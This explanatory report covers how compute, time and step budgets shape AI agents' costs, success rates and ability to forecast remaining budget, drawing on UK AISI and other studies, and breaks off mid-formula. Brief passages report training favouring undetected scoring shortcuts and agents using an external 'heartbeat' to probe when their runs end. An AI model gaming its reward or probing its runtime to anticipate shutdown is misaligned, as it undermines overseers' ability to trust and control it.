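# How compute, time and step budgets shape the behaviour of AI agents

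## What is an agent's budget, and how does it limit the agent?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, running in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a command line or a web search, reads the result and repeats these steps until it stops or is stopped. The agent's budget is how much text, time or money it may use on the task, or how many actions it may take. Agents nearly always have a budget, because computation costs money and agents do not reliably notice when they are making no progress. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the software that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, gives two reasons for a limit: a model can get stuck on a task that it has no realistic prospect of completing, and a single command can hang indefinitely.

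Budgets differ in what they count. They also work differently depending on whether software enforces them or a prompt only describes them, and on whether the agent can see them.

### The agent loop

A programmer might ask Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine, to fix a function that gets dates wrong in leap years. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a note on the working directory and the agent's permissions, followed by the programmer's request. It converts this text into tokens, the units (often parts of words) used to measure a model's input and output. The model then produces tokens that form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files. If it requests a tool call,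 the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

One such pass, a model call together with the tool calls it makes, is a step. In the second step the agent might open the date function, in the third run the tests and find two failures, in the fourth change a line, and in the fifth run the tests again. When the model writes a message without a tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the programmer. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is the run's trajectory. Many sources say "turn" where others say "step", but the meaning of "turn" varies. UK AISI uses it for a single model call, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's closing message, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

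### Why cost can grow faster than the number of steps

Codex keeps no record of the conversation on the server, so every request carries the whole history. If each step adds *k* tokens, the first call processes *k* input tokens, the second 2*k*, and the *n*th *nk*. The total is

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2,

of which only *k*·*n* tokens are new. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

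Prompt caching removes most of this repeated computation. When a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that it uses again when processing later tokens. OpenAI explains that the provider can save those values for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuse them on the next call. Bolin says that cache hits make the computation needed to run the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically.

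Caching does not make the bill quite linear in the number of steps. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $5 per million to write tokens to a five-minute cache and $0.20 per million to read them back. With 2,000 new tokens per step and a cache that works perfectly, the input costs are as follows.

| Steps | New tokens | Input tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
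|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $0.99 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | $40.40 | $2.98 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 40.2 million | $160.80 | $9.96 |

The table leaves out the charge for tokens the model writes, which rises only in proportion to the number of steps if the model writes about the same amount at each step. Even with caching, four times as many steps cost ten times as much, because every step adds a small charge for re-reading the agent's entire history. At these prices, re-reading costs more than writing after 51 steps.

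The cache covers a prompt only up to the first difference from an earlier one, so changing the model or the available tools in the middle of a run forces the provider to reprocess everything after the change. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex lost cache hits because it listed its tools in an inconsistent order. Slow tools can also cause cache misses. If the tests for the date function take ten minutes, a five-minute cache entry can expire while they run, and at step 100 the next call then costs about a dollar in input instead of about five cents.

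### The context window and compaction

The context window also limits how long an agent's history can grow. It is the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, including the output it is generating. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the size as 1 million tokens for its current models and 200,000 for older ones. At 2,000 tokens per step, an agent would fill these windows in 500 and 100 steps respectively. Caching does not raise the limit, because cached tokens still occupy the window. Even within the window, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, according to Anthropic.

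Agents get past this ceiling by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. In the first version of Codex, the user had to type a command to compact the history; now the software does it automatically once the history passes a threshold. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the default threshold in its testing software as 90% of the window. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward but that people are not meant to read, which can make it hard to find out later what information the agent still had. Summaries can also omit details, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarization prompt when the default summary leaves out something that a later turn needs. For the date function, the missing detail might be the agent's reason for rejecting its first fix.

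Compaction also slows the growth in total input. If the 100-step run above compacts its history after every 25 steps into a summary of 5,000 tokens, the input falls from 10.1 million tokens to about 3 million, not counting the calls that write the summaries. No step's input exceeds 55,000 tokens. A context window is not a budget, because it limits how much one call can take in, while a run with compaction can use many windows' worth of text.

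### What a budget can count

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, put the idea of a hard budget into symbols. Let *b*ₜ be what remains at step *t* and *C*(*a*ₜ) the cost of the action that the agent takes there. Then

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ − *C*(*a*ₜ).

In one formulation, the budget *b* has two components, tool calls and output tokens. The effective remaining share is the smaller of the two fractions left, so an agent with 18 of its 20 searches but only a tenth of its tokens has an effective share of 0.1. Only successful tool calls count against the tool-call budget, so a failed search uses up nothing but the tokens the agent took to write it.

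An agent can keep using any resource its budget doesn't count. A cap on steps doesn't limit the size of each step. Anthropic's models with the larger context window can generate up to 128,000 tokens in one request, which costs $2.56 on Claude Opus 5.5, while the output for a step that writes a 300-token command costs less than a cent. A cap on tool calls doesn't limit the reasoning between them, and one call can start a script that runs a thousand commands. A token budget doesn't limit running time, so a test suite that runs for an hour and prints one line uses very little of it.

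A wall-clock limit includes delays that have nothing to do with how well the agent works. Under a 15-minute limit, three runs of a four-minute test suite leave the agent three minutes for everything else. The same agent may finish on a fast machine but run out of time on a slow one, or when the provider's servers are busy. UK AISI therefore offers a separate limit on working time, which excludes most waiting.

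A budget in money combines several of these quantities, at prices that vary. Two dollars buys 100,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 or 4 million from the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, as long as prompts stay under 100,000 tokens. Hardware limits, such as the memory and processors available to the agent's tools, mostly limit the agent by making its work take longer. Sometimes they make a task impossible. An agent cannot run tests that need more memory than the machine has, however many tokens the agent has left.

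Two token budgets of the same size may not be comparable. If an agent adds 2,000 new tokens per step, a budget of 500,000 runs out during the 22nd step when it counts everything the model processes on every call, as UK AISI's token limit does by default. The same budget lasts 250 steps when it counts each token once, as in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. Li and colleagues count only what the model writes. Models also divide text into tokens differently; Anthropic estimates that its newer ones need about 30% more tokens for the same text. A comparison of agents "at equal budget" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters counted.

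### Hard or advisory, visible or hidden

A hard limit is a budget that the surrounding software enforces by ending the run. An advisory budget is one that a developer asks the agent to keep to, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding it. A trajectory is truncated when a hard limit ends it before the agent has finished. The agent repairing the date function may have changed the line but not run the tests, or edited only one of two files that must be consistent. UK AISI still scores whatever output exists at that point, and notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect".

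An advisory budget has to be visible because it works only if the agent knows about it. A hard limit can be visible or hidden. An agent that can't see its limit has no reason to save anything for the end, and its run is cut off wherever it happens to be. If the limit is visible, the agent can adjust before reaching it, for example by picking the simpler fix, skipping the second test run, or writing a note on what remains undone. Limits usually aren't visible. Anthropic gives a running count of the remaining context window to only two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent built on any other Claude model has to guess how much remains unless the developer supplies a figure.

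An experimenter can also tell an agent about a limit that does not exist, for example that three steps remain when the run could continue for a hundred. This measures how the agent behaves when it believes its budget is scarce. If the experimenter instead imposes a hard limit and hides it, the experiment measures how scarcity affects the outcome when the agent is unaware of it. Findings from one kind of experiment are weak evidence about the other, and a paper with "budget" in its title may have used either.

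A limit can also apply either to a single model call or to the whole task. A call can hit its limit and break off mid-sentence while most of the task's budget remains, and a long series of small calls can exhaust the task's budget without any of them coming near the per-call limit. Developers often need both. UK AISI's software checks the task's token limit when the agent calls the model, so a call that starts just below the limit can finish well above it unless a per-call cap limits the excess.

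A reasoning-effort setting influences an agent's behaviour, but unlike a budget, it doesn't track usage or stop the agent at a limit. On Anthropic's models, a developer can choose among levels from "low" to "max", and lower levels generally produce less reasoning and fewer, terser tool calls. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, the model still thinks at some length about a hard enough problem, and the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Effort can also change what the agent does, as well as how much it writes. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check at the low setting. A developer who lowers effort to save money may therefore see some of the behaviour one might expect from a short budget, even without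 a budget in place.

### Limits during training and limits in use

All the limits so far apply to a finished model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same however a run ends. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that changes the weights. The model attempts a task many times, and a scoring program gives each trajectory a reward, such as 1 if the date function passes its tests and 0 if it does not. A gradient step then adjusts the weights slightly, making the choices in higher-scoring trajectories more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less so. This repeats over many tasks.

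If a cap of 30 steps applies during training, and the scoring program gives no reward to runs that are cut off, training favours whatever reaches a rewarded result within 30 steps. That may be direct, efficient work, or it may be a shortcut that the scoring program fails to detect. This can happen even if the agent never sees the cap, because the cap affects which runs are rewarded, and those rewards shape the weights. The resulting habits can persist in later runs that have no cap. A cap that applies only after training can cut a run short, or change the agent's plans if the prompt mentions it, but it does not change the weights that the next run starts from.

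## How much does an agent's success depend on the size of its budget?

On many hard tasks, agents keep improving with extra tokens well past the limits that published tests usually set, but on others a budget hundreds of times larger adds almost nothing. How much a larger budget helps depends on the kind of task, the model, and whether the agent can find out that its answer is wrong.

The broadest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and added the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. They counted tokens to measure inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task.

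### How the experiment worked

The six models were three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of the benchmarks test programming. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro involves making changes to real software projects. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, which the agent answers in code. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations that another model grades against criteria written by physicians. On these last two, the agent has no tools and can only think and submit answers.

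In the cybersecurity tests, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

Each run had a hard limit, from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The model rereads its history at every call, and those tokens count toward the limit each time, so the budgets allow less new work than their size suggests. On the five main benchmarks, the software compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

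An agent could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other half, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. A separate model ended the run if it judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

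McFadyen and colleagues report the results as a curve over tokens. For run *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens used by the first correct one. Success at budget *t* is then the share of runs that have produced a correct answer by that point:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*).

A curve defined this way cannot fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. It measures what an agent can achieve if somebody picks out its best answer. When the team scored the runs without feedback on only their first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

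### Gains by benchmark

The table gives the average gain across models when the budget rises from the highest limit used in published tests to the limit used in the study. Some published tests limit turns or hours instead of tokens, so the team estimated equivalent token limits from its own runs. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the study's limit to the published one.

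| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

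Terminal-Bench looks insensitive to budget in the fourth column and very sensitive in the fifth. Its usual time limits vary by task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours with a median of 15 minutes, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest of these. The study therefore raised that longest limit by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the new one. Performance does level off on SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling an already large budget raised the score by a third of a point.

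The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems, which makes each worth 8.3 points, and because the gain varied across models by about as much as the average gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents received feedback on whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they did not.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports larger gains of about 25% on the software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million. The summary doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The Humanity's Last Exam figure can't be in percentage points, because scores rose by an average of only 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. A relative increase fits,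 since a 22% rise to the average score of about 42% at 5 million tokens would be some 7.5 points. The 25% is probably relative too, although the published numbers don't confirm this. It is much larger than the Terminal-Bench gain in the table because it is measured from 1 million tokens instead of 7.3 million.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that agents solved around 8% of its 71 narrow cyber tasks (about six) only with 10 million tokens or more, and some only with as many as 50 million. In an earlier comparison with Irregular, a security company, AISI found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field.

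HealthBench is the clear exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, meaning they gained less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI attributes such plateaus to weak feedback, since extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. Weak feedback can't be the whole explanation here, because in half of the HealthBench runs the agent saw its score after every answer, and even those runs gained only 0.5 points. The score didn't show which of the physicians' criteria the answer had missed, so it may have been of little use to the agent. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, or that the grading may be unable to detect further improvement.

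### Why longer tasks need more tokens

Part of the reason that success rises smoothly with budget is that tasks differ in how many tokens they need. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For each task it compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The two are related by a power law,

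*T* = *c* · *h*^α,

where *T* is the number of tokens, *h* the human working time, *c* a constant and α a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2.

A cap of *B* tokens then rules out every task longer than (*B*/*c*)^(1/α). Shorter tasks are unaffected, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, however capable the agent. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, and readers could not have told from the result which ones came close.

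AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Those numbers climb faster than the fitted exponents imply. Under the exponents, going from one hour to a 40-hour week would multiply the tokens by 13 to 40, so 5 million tokens for an hour's work would become at most 200 million for a week's. Both the exponents and the rule of thumb come from work that AISI described as forthcoming, and it notes wide variation around the trend. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved. If the longest tasks needed more tokens than any agent had, they are missing, and the true relation could be steeper.

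Very long tasks seem to use very large token budgets. In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. According to AISI, the model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

### How the cap changes measured progress

Researchers often describe an agent's ability by its time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. An agent with a 14-hour horizon may finish a 14-hour task in far less than 14 hours, or it may take longer.

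The token cap has a large effect on an agent's measured time horizon. At the current frontier, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

If running out of tokens were the only reason for failure, then under the power law the 20-fold increase in budget would have made the longest solvable task 20 times longer at an exponent of 1.0, and about 70 times longer at 0.7. It became seven times longer. The comparison is rough, because the law describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success four times out of five. Still, it suggests that agents with 50 million tokens fail many long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

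A low cap also makes progress between models look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

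The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the horizon estimates are uncertain. In its earlier analysis, AISI said it kept the 2.5-million-token cap partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. It also said that only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, so a 14-hour estimate depends on very few tasks. AISI fitted that estimate with a penalised regression, which can produce a finite horizon even when an agent solves nearly every task, but the result then depends partly on the penalty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also reports AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours at the same cap.

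McFadyen and colleagues separate the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the fitted trend implies that the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on tasks within its reach, or about 40% as many on tasks that all the models could solve.

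Published scores are hard to compare for the same reason. The team reviewed 61 published sources on these benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit. A difference between two models' scores may therefore be partly due to a difference in their budgets.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A developer with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several independent ones. Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of runs with the full budget. If it succeeds in 5% of runs with a tenth of the budget, ten short runs give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the long run is better. If it succeeds in 10% of short runs, the figure is 65%, and the short runs are better. In general, with *k* attempts and total budget *B*, dividing the budget pays when

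1 − (1 − *p*(*B*/*k*))^*k* > *p*(*B*),

where *p* is the chance of success in one run of the given size. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise the successful one.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison with *k* = 10. The success rates below are averages across the six models at each benchmark's full budget. For HealthBench, success means scoring above the median.

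| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting a budget into several short attempts beats one long attempt even at relatively small budgets if the agent can answer the question in one short stretch of reasoning, where a fresh start may lead to a different idea. On tasks where each step builds on the last, such as repairing a program, every attempt has to repeat the early work. An attempt with a tenth of the budget may run out before the agent reaches the hard part, so splitting helps only when the total budget is very large. Newer models benefit less from splitting.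 On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

The gains in the table are available only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is right. A test suite may do that for code, but there is often no such check for medical advice, the subject of HealthBench, which shows the largest gain. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) tested methods that have to settle on one answer, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with at most seven tool steps per attempt. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, three attempts followed by a vote raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.4% but used three times as many tokens. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the same method raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.3%, well within the variation between repeats.

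Retrying after a written critique of the previous attempt did better, scoring 46.0% on HotPotQA and 78.4% on FEVER, but used about five times the tokens of a single attempt. Simhadri stopped the retries as soon as an answer matched the true one, so these results overstate how well an agent would do if it had to decide for itself when to stop. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one extra call to revise a finished answer raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% and used 28% more tokens. Voting reached only 79.2% and used three times as many tokens as a single attempt.

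Resubmitting within one run is a third way to use the budget, and it helped on all five main benchmarks in the AISI study. The gain in success from the first submission to the best ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points when agents were told they were wrong and 9.3 when they were not. Feedback had a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically clear effect on the other three. Agents working on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench can run code to test their ideas, which may be why feedback added little there.

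### Budgets in minutes

Token budgets don't count the time that tools take to run. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each of four scientific tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task, the agent had access to a published specialist model, which it had to find, understand and run with its own code. The team also varied the agent's model, the information it received, its reasoning and the instructions to check its work, and ran each of 432 combinations five times per task.

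On three of the tasks the specialist is better than the agent's own model. The main measure there is the share of the gap that the agent closes,

*G* = (*S* − *B*)/(*R* − *B*),

where *S* is the agent's score, *B* the score of its model without tools or specialist, and *R* the specialist's score. The main experiment used three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba.

| Model | Change in *G* from 5 to 20 minutes, all finished runs | Same change, only in set-ups with finished runs at all three limits | Share of run time spent on tools |
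|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (small) | −0.067 | −0.045 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (medium) | −0.030 | −0.021 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (large) | +0.025 | +0.036 | 55% |

Much of the apparent decline in the smaller models' scores with more time comes from which runs the average includes. About a fifth of all runs hit the time limit and so have no score. A longer limit lets more weak runs finish and enter the average, which lowers it. When Wiedmann and colleagues compared only set-ups with at least three finished runs at every limit, the small model scored 0.81 with 5 minutes and 0.82 with 20. More runs finished with more time at every model size, but *G* doesn't reflect this benefit. An operator who needs an answer of some kind would count an unfinished run as a failure, and by that standard the longer limit would look better.

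On the redshift task, agents' scores depended more on what they knew than on how long they had. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Agents that received no extra information scored −0.43 with 5 minutes and −0.71 with 20, which is consistent with agents pursuing a wrong approach further. Agents that knew how to load and call the specialist improved with more time, from −0.61 to −0.38. Agents with a full recipe scored 0.75 at every limit, so they needed no more than 5 minutes.

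The ranking was different in a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, where the time limit had the largest effect of any factor on all three tasks. On RNA folding, the difference between the best and worst time limit was 1.8 times the typical variation between identical runs, compared with 0.07 times for the large Qwen model. Developers therefore can't assume that a time limit tuned on one model will suit another.

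Running tools took 54% to 73% of the time across the five models in the study, and Sonnet 5 had the highest share. A wall-clock budget in this setting therefore mostly limits how much code an agent can run. If Sonnet 5 generated text twice as fast, its runs would be only about 14% shorter. Faster tools, or more processors to run them, could save more time.

### Where more budget does not help

An agent gains nothing from tokens it doesn't use. In the AISI study's runs without feedback, between 92% and 100% ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. A higher limit would have made no difference to those runs. (Whether agents can judge how much more work a task needs is the subject of the next section.)

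A budget also doesn't help much when the agent has committed to a poor method. On the fourth task of Wiedmann and colleagues, a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions, the specialist scored 67% and the agents' own models alone scored about 97%, yet 99.8% of runs used the specialist. The team then gave some agents a tool that scored their current answers on request. On the other three tasks, this raised *G* for the medium Qwen model from 0.82 to 0.92, with runs about 30% longer. On the astronomy questions, it raised accuracy only from 71% to 73%. The agents could see that their score was mediocre, but few seem to have tried answering the questions themselves.

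Working longer can also make an agent's results worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite two 2025 papers as evidence of this, one by Gema and colleagues and one by Laban and colleagues. The main curves in the McFadyen paper could not have shown such a decline, because they count a correct answer given at any point in a run. The decline did occur in the HealthBench agents that gave up good answers, and probably in the uninformed redshift agents. A user who receives only the final answer gets the worse result. Longer runs also give agents more opportunities to take unsafe actions.

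Newer models make better use of a budget on average, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Someone who uses an agent for one kind of work would therefore need to test it on that work, since a newer model with a larger budget may do worse there. A few runs are not enough, because scores can vary widely even when nothing is changed. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores among serious attempts came from repeating the same set-up.

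## Do agents know how much budget they have left, and how much they need?

Agents know only partly how much budget they have left and how much they need. An agent with a budget of 100 searches needs three separate abilities to use it well. It has to read a running count of the searches it has made, forecast how many more the question will take, and change its strategy when the forecast is bad, for example by dropping a line of enquiry that would use up everything left. Agents do the first fairly well when they have a count to read, the second poorly, and the third unevenly.

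### Telling the time

A language model has no internal clock, so an agent has to infer the time from the text in its context. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes one way to do this without a tool. Given its generation speed, a model could estimate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written. At 60 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens take 100 seconds. The method fails when the model has to wait for a user to type or a tool to run, because it has no way to measure how long the wait lasted. Tool calls took more than half of the running time in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, so an agent that counted only its own tokens would have missed most of that time.

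Models' unaided estimates of how long a task takes are poor. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks. Before a task, the models predicted four to seven times the actual duration, often giving minutes for work that took seconds. Afterwards, their estimates were off by about a factor of ten in either direction. The models also ranked tasks poorly by duration. On pairs where the tasks' apparent complexity was misleading, GPT-5 picked the longer task 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In agentic settings with several steps, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

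The agents tested in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) got much of their knowledge of elapsed time from timestamps and clocks. The study asked them after a run how long it had taken, then asked again with those cues removed from the record. Without the cues, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. The error grew mostly on short questions that the agents had stretched to fill a requested time.

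An agent can have access to the current time and still not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to call a tool again. For example, a stock price from two minutes ago may be recent enough to reuse, but one from three days ago is not. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents kept failing this test even when given timestamps.

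A better sense of time also carries a risk. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that probably came from internal OpenAI runs. Those agents used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end.

### How BAGEN tests forecasts

Tokens are easier to meter than minutes because the surrounding software already counts them. Estimating how many more a task will need is harder. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models in four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle, with a budget of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions by searching, with a budget of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it works on real software issues, with up to 160 steps. In Warehouse, it runs a supply chain with limits on money, weeks and storage space.

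In the test, an agent first does the task without a budget constraint while software records every step, the tokens it used and the outcome. The researchers then show the same model the record of the first step, along with a budget and a summary of the tokens used so far, and ask whether the agent can still finish within the budget. The model answers with either a range for the tokens still needed or the word "impossible". The researchers repeat the question after every later step except the last, and compare each answer with what happened in the recorded run. Because the model is always given the usage figures, the test measures how well it forecasts the tokens it will need, not whether it can track the tokens it has used.

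For step *k*, let *L*ₖ and *H*ₖ be the ends of the range, and *R*ₖ the amount that the recorded run went on to use. On runs that succeeded, the score is

*S*ₖ = max(0, 1 − (*H*ₖ − *L*ₖ)/*R*ₖ) if *L*ₖ ≤ *R*ₖ ≤ *H*ₖ, and 0 otherwise.

An answer of "impossible" on a successful run also scores 0. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent asked which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The agent has a budget of 1,400 tokens. It uses 420 to find the author, 390 to look up his education and 180 to answer. After the first search, the model predicts that it needs another 450 to 700 tokens. It actually needs 570, so the score is 1 − 250/570, or 0.56. After the second search, it predicts 120 to 250 and needs 180. This range is about half as wide, but the score falls to 1 − 130/180, or 0.28, because the formula divides the width by the number of tokens still needed. If the agent had needed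 710 tokens after the first search, the first forecast would have scored 0 because the true figure was 10 tokens outside the range.

### Results

The table gives each model's success rate, followed by its hit rate. The hit rate is the share of estimates, among successful runs only, that gave a range containing the true cost. Warehouse has no success rate because the agent there tries to make as much money as it can.

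| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse (hits only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% / 30.3% | 75.8% / 23.1% | 56.2% / 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% / 22.3% | 71.1% / 36.5% | 51.6% / 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% / 23.2% | 53.9% / 20.7% | 39.1% / 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% / 44.3% | 68.0% / 21.4% | 35.2% / 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% / 6.5% | 35.2% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 10.8% | 17.3% |

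More than half of the ranges contained the true cost in only one of the twenty cells. The models that solved the most tasks were not reliably the best forecasters either. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they describe it in one place as between success and hit rate, and in another as between success and the judgement of whether the task is feasible. The 15 pairs of success and hit rates in the table give a correlation of about 0.44, but this depends entirely on Qwen3-235B, which is weak at both. Without it, the correlation is about −0.06, so success on these tasks does not predict forecasting ability among the four stronger models.

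In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how many tokens they still needed more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models did so more than stronger ones. Forecasts of time tend to err in the opposite direction. Garikaparthi found that models guessed too high, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that most forecasts of running time were too long. This may be because models learn about duration from text about human work, which is slow, but leave failed attempts and repairs out of their token forecasts. Since the errors run in opposite directions, a developer cannot correct both kinds of forecast with the same safety margin.

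The models warned late about runs that were going to fail. After 60% of the budget was gone, they still judged more than 70% of these runs feasible, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth. On Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly declared a run impossible, although runs there often lasted only two or three steps. Seeing more of a run didn't reliably improve the models' judgements. On Sokoban, Gemini's score on a combined measure of feasibility judgements was 21.9 points higher over all steps than at the first step, but on SWE-bench, Qwen's score was 12.5 points lower.

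A simple calculation sometimes does as well as the model. If *C*ₖ is the cost after *k* of *T* steps, extrapolation predicts a remaining cost of

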